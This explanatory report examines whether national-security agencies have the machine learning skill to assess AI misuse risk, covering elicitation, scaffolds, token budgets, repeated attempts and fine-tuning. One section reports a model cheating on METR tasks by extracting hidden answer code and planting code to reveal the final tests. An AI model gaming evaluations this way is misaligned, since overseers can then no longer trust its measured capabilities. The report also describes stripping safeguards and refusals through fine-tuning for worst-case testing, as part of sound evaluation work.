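# Do national-security agencies have the machine learning expertise to assess AI misuse?

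## What does assessing AI misuse involve?

A misuse assessment is a judgement of how much an AI model would help a person or group cause serious harm, such as a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. AI companies assess their own models before release, and governments now do some of this work too, through security agencies and civilian institutes. Security agencies are the intelligence, defence and weapons bodies that work with classified information, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the nuclear weapons laboratories in the United States, and GCHQ in Britain. Civilian institutes are outside the security services, and their main work is testing AI models. The main ones are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025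 and has since been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

An assessor has to know what the harmful act requires and find out what the model can do. People usually credit security agencies with the first kind of knowledge, part of which is secret. It is harder to establish whether they have much of the second, because most of the public evidence is American and British and agencies keep much of their capability secret.

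### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new language model could help someone with a little knowledge of biology and bad intentions prepare a biological attack. The evaluator gives the model a set of questions about planning laboratory work and reports that it fails them. The value of that report depends on a series of choices. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute written mainly for AI developers, describes these choices in some detail.

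The work starts with a description of the threat, which the institute calls a threat profile. It covers the harmful task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how that use could lead to actual harm. For the laboratory questions, the evaluator has to decide whether the attacker is a lone amateur or an organised group with money and access to a laboratory, since a model that is no help to the group may still help the amateur a lot. Writing the profile takes almost entirely weapons knowledge, and secret intelligence about real groups can improve it. Machine learning expertise is needed for one part, because the attacker traits the institute lists include the ability to build tools around a model, retrain it on private data and get past its safeguards. Somebody who has never done these things will struggle to judge how hard they are.

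Next, the evaluator needs access to the model. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. A model with these safeguards may refuse a question it could have answered, and a careless evaluator will count the refusal as a failure. So the evaluator needs a version without safeguards, to measure ability, and a version with them, to see what an ordinary user would get. CAISI stated in May 2026 that developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, which can include the least restricted version and the model's internal computations. Working with such a version takes machine learning skill, contracts and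 secure computers, but no knowledge of weapons.

Knowledge of the harmful act matters most when choosing the tasks to test. An evaluator cannot safely have people build a weapon with the model's help, so the test has to use a substitute. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes several: a harmless version of the task that requires the same skills, a single step of it, a task that experts think draws on similar abilities, or one that is plainly easier than the real thing. If a model fails at an easier task, or at a step that no attacker can skip, that is good evidence that it could not manage the whole, but failure at a loosely similar task is only weak evidence. A reassuring report therefore assumes that a model that cannot plan the laboratory work in the test cannot help much with the attack, and only a biologist or weapons specialist can vouch for that.

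The format of the questions also matters. One test of practical virology knowledge, the VCT, consists of 322 scenario-based questions written by PhD-level virologists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes automated tests of this kind as broad and repeatable, but limited as models of real misuse, in which a person tries something, fails, and asks another question. Machine learning experts contribute at this stage mostly by checking whether the questions already appeared in the model's training data, which would inflate the score.

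The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The evaluator rewrites the prompts, allows a larger computing budget and repeated attempts, and builds a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, which can add skills or remove refusals. Under-elicitation happens when weak effort leaves the score well below what the model can do. The institute advises evaluators to push performance as high as these methods allow and, where an attacker could put in more effort than they did, to account for the difference when interpreting the score. The European code has a similar rule, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes as a duty to match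 what potential misuse actors could manage. Nearly all of this is machine learning work, though a biologist helps with small parts of it, such as naming the software that a working laboratory would use.

Grading depends more on domain expertise. Anyone with an answer key can mark a multiple-choice question, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a written laboratory plan is precise and accurate enough to help someone malicious. A second AI model can grade against a rubric instead, but this adds error, and measuring that error takes machine learning skill. Secrecy can also make grading harder, because a grader without access to a classified answer may be unable to tell a correct response from a plausible wrong one.

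A graded score still describes only the model. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it. The direct way to measure it is a trial in which some novices use the model and others use the tools they already had. A trial needs both kinds of knowledge, because someone has to design a safe, realistic task and someone has to make sure the model performs at its best for participants. Without a trial, analysts estimate risk from benchmark scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk posed by attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how a given benchmark score would change each factor in an attack, and a simulation combines their estimates and the uncertainty in them into a distribution for the total risk.

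Suppose, for illustration, that an attack requires planning, obtaining materials and laboratory work, and that an amateur has a 10 per cent chance of completing the first step, 5 per cent for the second and 10 per cent for the third, assuming success at each previous step. The chance of completing all three is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. If a model raises only the planning figure, to 40 per cent, the overall chance rises to 0.002, or 1 in 500. Testing the model can reveal this fourfold increase, but not the other two percentages, the number of people who would try, or the damage a successful attack would do. Uplift does not always mean a new ability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes a companion analysis that found uplift across types of cyberattack. In some, the model did things the attacker could not, while in others it raised the volume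 of attacks or enabled less skilled people to carry them out.

Judging the risk means weighing the uplift estimate together with factors outside the model, including attackers' motives, existing controls on materials, and how well the company's safeguards hold up. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests leaving a margin of safety because attackers may have time, resources and knowledge that testers lacked. Deciding how large to make that margin takes both machine learning and national-security experts, because it depends on what more capable users could get the model to do and who those users might be.

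Finally, the assessor estimates how the result will change with the next models. The institute recommends forecasting from deployed models similar to the planned one, while warning that training data, computing power and model size are imprecise guides to dangerous capabilities. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes "estimated timelines to higher tiers" of risk in its sample safety framework. One common measure is a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. Forecasting mainly requires machine learning expertise, but a weapons specialist has to say which future abilities would make a difference.

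### Two ways for the report to be wrong

The evaluator's finding that the model fails the laboratory-planning questions could be falsely reassuring, because the questions may test the wrong skill. Perhaps amateurs can piece together a plan from textbooks, and usually fail because they cannot work out why an experiment went wrong. A model could then fail every planning question and still be dangerous because it can troubleshoot. That would be a domain error, which skilled prompting cannot fix.

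A model can also fail a test with good questions because the evaluator made a machine learning error in running it. The evaluator may have left the safeguards on, or given the model one attempt per question, no search tool, and too little computing power to finish its reasoning. The same model might pass if someone with more practice ran the test.

Both errors lead to the same conclusion in the report, and each is hard to spot with only the other kind of expertise. A virologist reading the transcripts sees wrong answers and has no particular reason to suspect the settings. An engineer may see that the test was run carefully without realizing that its questions were irrelevant. Tests can also err in the opposite direction. The institute cautions that cheap early benchmarks can suggest dangerous capabilities that more realistic tests do not confirm.

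Each error corresponds to an institutional shortage. The machine learning gap is security agencies' shortage of people who can elicit, modify and forecast AI models. The classified-knowledge gap is AI testers' lack of secret knowledge about weapons, methods and adversaries. Closing the second gap requires security clearances, which are permissions to see classified information that governments grant after a background investigation, normally only to citizens. This gap covers only secret knowledge, not all knowledge of the domain. Many university virologists could spot a badly chosen laboratory question without seeing secret documents, but much less of the relevant nuclear knowledge is available to outsiders.

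### How the United States divided the work

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued on 24 October 2024, made the clearest public assignment of testing jobs. It gave general testing to the Commerce Department, acting through the institute that later became CAISI. The institute was to be the main contact for AI developers and lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models (the most advanced ones) before release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as models acting autonomously. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy.

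The agencies that held the secrets were responsible for classified testing. The NSA had 120 days to develop tests of how far a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy, working mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, also had 120 days to work towards a facility for nuclear and radiological tests. Within 180 days, the department was to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model, taking no more than 30 days after receiving the model. It was to test the model both largely unmodified and, where appropriate, fine-tuned.

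No agency received a comparable order for classified biological and chemical tests. Instead, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap, which had to address how to keep such tests from looking like weapons development. Homeland Security was to supply threat information and help interpret results, and Energy was to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities.

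The plan linked the civilian institute to the security agencies partly by requiring the agencies to share their results with it within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. It also called for the NSA and the Department of Energy to build lasting testing capabilities of their own. The plan assumed they could find the machine learning expertise to do so. The memorandum is good evidence of what the White House wanted in 2024, but not of whether any agency met its deadlines.

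In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced NSM-25, along with associated guidance. The administration's fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), dismisses the old memorandum as outdated and a burden on AI adoption. Public documents only partly replace NSM-25's assignments for testing AI models. NSPM-11 deals mostly with getting AI into military and intelligence use. It requires the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and evaluation within 120 days, but the surrounding text suggests that these are for checking whether the systems agencies adopt are reliable and secure. The public text does not direct anyone to test whether a model would help build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and it is not addressed to the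 Secretary of Commerce. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain such an order. Cyber testing has a public successor in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which sets up a classified benchmarking process.

CAISI kept its role after the change, at least for a while, because that role also rested on the Commerce Secretary's direction. In May 2026, CAISI said its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, an interagency group it convenes. Weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the executive order (the Hindustan Times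 carried the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI continued testing internally. The Associated Press reported that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and was still not publishing research.

### The argument about security agencies

The case against leaving misuse assessment to a security agency alone has three premises.

1. A sound assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, of the harmful act and of the model.
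2. The machine learning kind is concentrated in AI companies and civilian institutes.
3. A security agency cannot acquire it quickly or borrow it safely.

The conclusion is that a security agency working alone will misjudge models.

The first premise has some official support. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes the government's knowledge of threat actors and past incidents as a complement to private organisations' understanding of what models can do. But even if true, the premise matters little if a competent analyst with standard software can get nearly the same score from a model as a specialist can. The first question is therefore how much the tester's skill changes what a model appears able to do. The next questions are who can judge what fine-tuning would add and who can forecast the next models.

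On the second premise, the 2024 White House memorandum says that much of the expertise behind modern AI is "concentrated in the private sector" and that there is a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government". Both remarks concern developing and adopting AI more than testing it for misuse, and neither singles out the security agencies. Assessing the premise requires knowing what machine learning expertise US security agencies have, and how much is in civilian institutes and AI companies. Secrecy makes the agencies' expertise hard to determine, since an agency that publishes no evaluations may still employ people who are good at them.

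The third premise combines two claims, that an agency might hire or train the experts it lacks and that it might rely on experts elsewhere. Relying on outside experts risks exposing secrets or depending on a company with a stake in the result. The first claim depends on whether it is harder to bring machine learning skill into the agencies or to bring classified knowledge to the people who already test models. The second depends on whether joint work can replace expertise inside one agency.

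Even if all the premises hold, they support only the claim that an agency on its own would make mistakes more often, which is weaker than the claim that it "will misjudge". Those mistakes would probably be underestimates, because a badly elicited model looks less capable than it is.

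## How much does testing skill change what a model appears able to do?

Showing that a model can do something is easier than showing that it cannot. If a model writes a program that breaks into a test computer, it plainly has that ability, but if it fails, the evaluator learns only that it failed with one prompt, one set of tools, one computing budget and a certain number of tries. In a misuse assessment, a model's ability means the best result anyone could get from it with a real attacker's resources. Evaluators try only some of the possible set-ups, so their best score usually falls short of that maximum, and they treat it as a lower bound on ability.

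The reasoning does not hold if the successes are not genuine, for instance because the model saw the answers in training or found a flaw in the test. It also does not show how far the score falls short of what the model can do, and so whether a security agency needs specialists to run its tests.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to estimate the size of the shortfall. They collected published results on prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing between answers, and fine-tuning data. For each method, they estimated the "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times as much training compute a model would need to perform as well without the method. Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Prompting a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks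 and needed no further training. Having a second model rate 100 candidate answers to a maths problem and submit the best had a gain above 26, though it made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. A large gain on one benchmark does not mean the model improved as much at everything else. Some of the gains are no longer available to evaluators because frontier models now reason step by step by default.

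### Prompts and tools

The easiest way to raise a model's score is to rewrite the prompt. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, cites experiments in which small formatting changes moved the accuracy of several older open models by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that changing the option labels from (A) to (1), or adding a space, can shift a score by about 5 points. An evaluator needs to try several wordings and read the model's answers closely enough to tell whether the prompt made the task clear, but does not need to know in advance which wording will work.

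Tools can make a bigger difference. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. Scores were low, and Meta concluded that language models were not yet likely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown software flaws, thought Meta had made the test unrealistically hard. Meta gave the model a program's source code and required a single answer, without letting it write out its reasoning or run the program.

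Their own system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter for calculations, a debugger for watching the program run, and a tool that submitted its answer for automatic checking. On the tests that involve overflowing a program's memory to produce an otherwise impossible result, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 on one attempt and 1.00 when allowed ten. With Meta's prompt, it reached only 0.20 in twenty attempts, so repetition explains little of the difference.

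Several separate things affected the score in the second group of tests, which asked the model to crash a program. GPT-4 Turbo started at 0.16. A more sensitive crash detector doubled that to 0.32 before the model had any new tools. With Naptime, the model then scored 0.36 on one attempt and 0.76 on twenty. But when Glazunov and Brand reviewed the results, they found that many of the programs had an unintended and much easier way to crash. After they removed it, the score for twenty attempts fell to 0.55.

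Weaker models gained less from the same tools. On the overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 after twenty attempts with Naptime, against 0.19 without it. Gemini 1.5 Flash at first scored only 0.26, and Glazunov and Brand saw from its attempts that it had not realised what the task was. Adding one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability raised the score to as much as 0.72.

Naptime supports the view that an evaluator needs both security and machine learning knowledge, rather than machine learning knowledge alone. The low score came from researchers at Meta, an AI company with many machine learning staff. The vulnerability researchers who corrected it knew how a human expert would do the job, and they had also spent about a year building systems around language models.

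Glazunov and Brand cautioned that solving small, self-contained exercises is far from doing independent hacking research. But Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how the successor system, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

### Scaffolds

A long task can produce more text than fits in a model's context window, the most it can take in at once. The scaffold controls what happens then. It might drop the oldest text or use compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary.

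ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, measured how much a model's score can depend on its scaffold, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. The games have nothing to do with weapons, but the comparison is unusually clean because one organisation ran the same model on the same games in two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored at best 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and uses compaction. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7 per cent in the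 adapter.

OpenAI had already criticised the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly. OpenAI staff who read the model's attempts saw it working out the game afresh after every move. The harness was discarding its private reasoning each time, and dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with the newer model support this finding.

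ARC Prize chose a plain, identical interface because it makes comparisons between companies fairer. A misuse assessor has a different purpose, because an attacker will use whatever works best with the model at hand. In this case, that meant two settings that OpenAI already uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, so anyone using those products had them, while a careful tester with a neutral scaffold did not.

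Avoiding this mistake takes little knowledge, but that knowledge is specific to one company and goes out of date quickly. Outside testers depend partly on the developer for it. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for third-party assessors when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its judgement partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation.

People can also misread test results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score was 62.7 per cent, which makes the improvement eightfold rather than thirteenfold.

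But a more elaborate scaffold is not always better. In its early guidelines, METR (2024) told evaluators to provide at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way of managing long tasks, and expected AI companies to have significantly better agents than METR's own. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested a similar expectation with two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which their developers had tuned for their own models. It compared them with two of METR's general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model advise, propose actions and rate the proposals.

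METR found no significant difference between the scaffolds. It redrew its results at random many times to see how often each scaffold would come out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of these samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. Claude Code looked as though it might be running out of tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write), so METR gave it four times as many, but the result barely changed.

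This is good evidence that refining an already competent scaffold adds little on software tasks. It is weaker evidence that anyone can do the testing, because all four scaffolds were competent and METR's staff still had to read the transcripts where one scaffold had done much worse than the one it was compared with. Some of those failures were correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because they contained a space or a line break.

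### Token budgets

Many tests stop once the model has used a fixed number of tokens. Until recently this limit made little difference to hacking tests, because models tended to get stuck early. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released around November 2025. UK AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran private hacking tasks with much higher token limits than usual. The models solved about 8 per cent of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which used a public set of hacking challenges, also found that offensive performance rises with more computing power.

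The token budget has a large effect on a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task it can complete. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best recent models could complete hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours with 80 per cent reliability when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. The second figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest of the institute's narrow hacking tasks takes a person 12 hours. Its simulated attack on a company network, *The Last Ones*, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Long tasks need more tokens, so tests with a low limit miss the results that matter most for serious misuse.

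However, the gain depends on the subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same simple scaffold throughout. It compared the largest inference budget that testers commonly used for each benchmark with a bigger one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
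|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions across many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard version) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

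The first two gains varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems. The gains in software were small, but the starting budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models stopped improving within a small budget. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and help little when it can't. If that is right, the token budget matters more in tests of cyberattacks than in written tests of biology, though a medical benchmark is only an indirect guide to biological weapons.

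Larger token budgets have limits even where they help. On UK AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of tokens added roughly the same number of points, so each successive gain took more tokens than the last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance eventually levelled off for models in every release period it examined. Models with more training compute scored higher at any budget, so an evaluator cannot turn a weak model into a strong one by letting it run for longer.

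Choosing a token budget takes some judgement but not much money. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. The evaluator then plots the score against the tokens used. If the score is still rising at the limit, the model would probably do better with more tokens, and the evaluator should report that.

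Some failures have causes other than a small token budget. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could not complete UK AISI's second simulated attack, *Cooling Tower*, which concerns the control systems of industrial equipment. UK AISI reported that the model had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network, so the test was weak evidence of its skill with industrial controls. A newer version of the model later completed both simulations. The institute's narrow hacking tasks, by contrast, are now too easy. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on even the longest ones with only 2.5 million tokens. Better elicitation would add almost nothing to those scores, so the institute needs harder tasks.

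### Repeated attempts and choosing the best answer

Models give different answers when they try the same task again, and a small chance of success grows quickly with repetition. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 per cent of independent attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64.

So an attacker with time for 20 attempts will probably succeed with a model that fails 19 times out of 20.

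Few attempts also make it hard to rule out a much higher success rate. Say an evaluator sees no successes in 10 independent attempts. The highest true rate, p, that is still compatible with this at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which ten straight failures would happen 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

A score of zero out of ten therefore allows a true rate of up to about 26 per cent. To bring that ceiling below 5 per cent, the evaluator would need 59 failures in a row. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of scoring zero in a ten-attempt test, but an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

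Even well-resourced testers run few attempts per task. McFadyen and colleagues ran five under each set of conditions, and zero successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45 per cent on that task. Their benchmark averages are more precise because they combine many tasks.

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false across a set of tasks. In the crash tests described above, before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.36 on one attempt with Naptime. With a 36 per cent chance on every program, it would have crashed 99 per cent of them within ten attempts, but it scored 0.69. Some programs were easy for it and others were close to impossible, so more attempts at the hard ones achieved little. An evaluator who reports only an average of 5 per cent doesn't show whether the model has a small chance at every task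 or always succeeds at one in 20 and never at the rest.

The evaluator also has to decide how to divide the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. Splitting the budget raised the score from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63 to 65 per cent on FrontierMath, where a short attempt may end before the model makes much progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. Testing newer models is simpler in this respect, because a single long run captures more of what they can do.

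Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which one worked. A hacker usually can, because an exploit either gives access to the computer or does not. An amateur biologist with 20 laboratory plans, 19 of them wrong, may have to carry out the experiments to find the right one. Scoring a model as successful if any of its 20 attempts works is therefore reasonable for hacking, but could badly overstate the danger from amateur biologists.

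McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit several answers to the same question can raise their scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 percentage points when the software indicated whether each answer was right, and 9 when it did not. Both figures give credit for any correct answer, even one the model later abandoned. Without feedback, scores on most benchmarks were lower when only the first or last answer counted. In a small pilot, having another AI model pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. To choose the right scoring rule for a misuse assessment, an evaluator has to know how an attacker would check an answer, which requires knowledge of the harmful act.

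### When a model cheats

The methods so far help evaluators avoid scoring a model too low, but a careless evaluator can also score it far too high. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate on METR's software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed what the final tests would check.

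METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but so few of the long tasks remained that the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

Neither way of scoring a cheating attempt is obviously correct. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model may have been able to solve the task honestly. But if it counts as a success, the model gets credit for software engineering it did not do. The cheating may be relevant to a cyber assessment, since finding hidden files and exploiting bugs are hacking skills, but these tasks were not designed to measure those skills. METR thinks the wording of the prompts and instructions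 can also influence how often a model cheats, so an evaluator may be able to reduce the problem by rewriting them.

Someone who looked only at the final scores and didn't check for cheating would have ended up with the figure above 270 hours. METR's method of checking, described in the February comparison of scaffolds, is to have an AI model scan every run for signs of cheating and a person review the runs it flags. For GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting the cheating did not give METR a usable number. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An agency with little experience of other models would have found that judgement harder to make.

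### What is routine and what still needs experts

Much of the mechanical work of testing a model no longer requires a specialist. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free, open-source testing framework that handles tasks, tools, scaffolds and scoring. McFadyen and colleagues built their experiments on Inspect and used its standard method of compaction. METR also runs its evaluations on Inspect, and could start its scaffold comparison from existing Inspect versions of Claude Code and Codex. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* adds a public checklist for people writing tests, including which kind of score suits which kind of result. A security agency can use all of this without hiring anyone from UK AISI. A competent software engineer should be able to give a model a command line, a large token budget and repeated attempts, and plot the results.

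There is less published guidance for more complicated tests. In July 2026 the international network of government AI institutes issued a best-practice document for testing, NAAIMES (2026). It excludes assessments that require domain experts and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It also excludes tests of agents, which use tools over many steps, on the grounds that they raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the closed environments in which they run. Other documents cover some of these questions, but the largest recent differences in score have appeared on long agent tasks.

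UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. The scientific part consists of familiar research practices: setting a baseline, running a pilot, keeping test answers out of the material used to develop the method, and reporting failures as well as successes. The craft includes designing prompts and scaffolds, and spotting what the institute calls "egregious failures". The protocol treats some of this as evolving norms, and UK AISI set up a working group to develop them. Another agency can copy the checklist more easily than it can assemble a similar group.

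The same protocol uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. This is harder than getting the highest possible score, because the evaluator has to decide which prompts a novice would think of and which scaffold a criminal group could build. A machine learning expert and an intelligence analyst might each get half of that right. For written tests, UK AISI's *Early insights from developing question-answer evaluations for frontier AI* identifies writing and automatically grading open-ended questions as the main challenge.

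Testing choices can clearly change a result enough to alter a safety decision, but it is less clear how much the tester's skill affects the result. These studies varied the settings, and none compared the scores that an expert team and an ordinary team got from the same model. Many of the biggest improvements came from steps that are simple once pointed out, such as adding a debugger, retaining the model's reasoning or raising a token limit. METR's comparison suggests that a better scaffold may add little after that, at least in software.

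The gap between a careless tester and a competent one is therefore probably much larger than the gap between a competent tester and the best. An agency with good engineers, generous budgets and Inspect could avoid most of the errors that experts have already documented, but it would be more vulnerable to new ones. ARC Prize and METR both specialise in testing AI models, and ARC Prize's scaffold and METR's tasks had worked well enough before GPT-5.6 Sol. In each case, someone had to read what the model was doing and recognise that the score was unreliable. Staff at an agency that tests a few models a year get little practice at this.

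## Who can judge what fine-tuning would add?

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas prompts, tools and larger token budgets bring out what it can already do. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers the model uses to turn input text into a reply. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers give the model examples of good answers and adjust the weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

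The data and computing needed for fine-tuning depend on the goal. One worked example can be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, while teaching it new skills can take hundreds of tasks and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Larger models also need more memory. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single graphics processor holds. Training the model takes even more memory than running it.

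Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, whose licence allows modification. Anyone can download the weights of such a model and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The assessor therefore has to judge the most dangerous model that somebody could make from the released one. The same is true of a closed model if someone steals its weights, and to a lesser extent if its developer lets customers fine-tune it.

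### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, when it was preparing to release the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had machine learning skill, good training software, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker themselves, using the reinforcement learning system that trains OpenAI's own reasoning models.

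The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with slightly adjusted training settings it did as well as before on a general science test. They then trained one version further on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models to see whether releasing it would give attackers anything they did not already have.

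On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of roughly 20 per cent. But it scored below the experts' 54 per cent on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even with training data aimed at that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three.

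Training the model on hacking improved it very little. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. It had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and stopping too soon.

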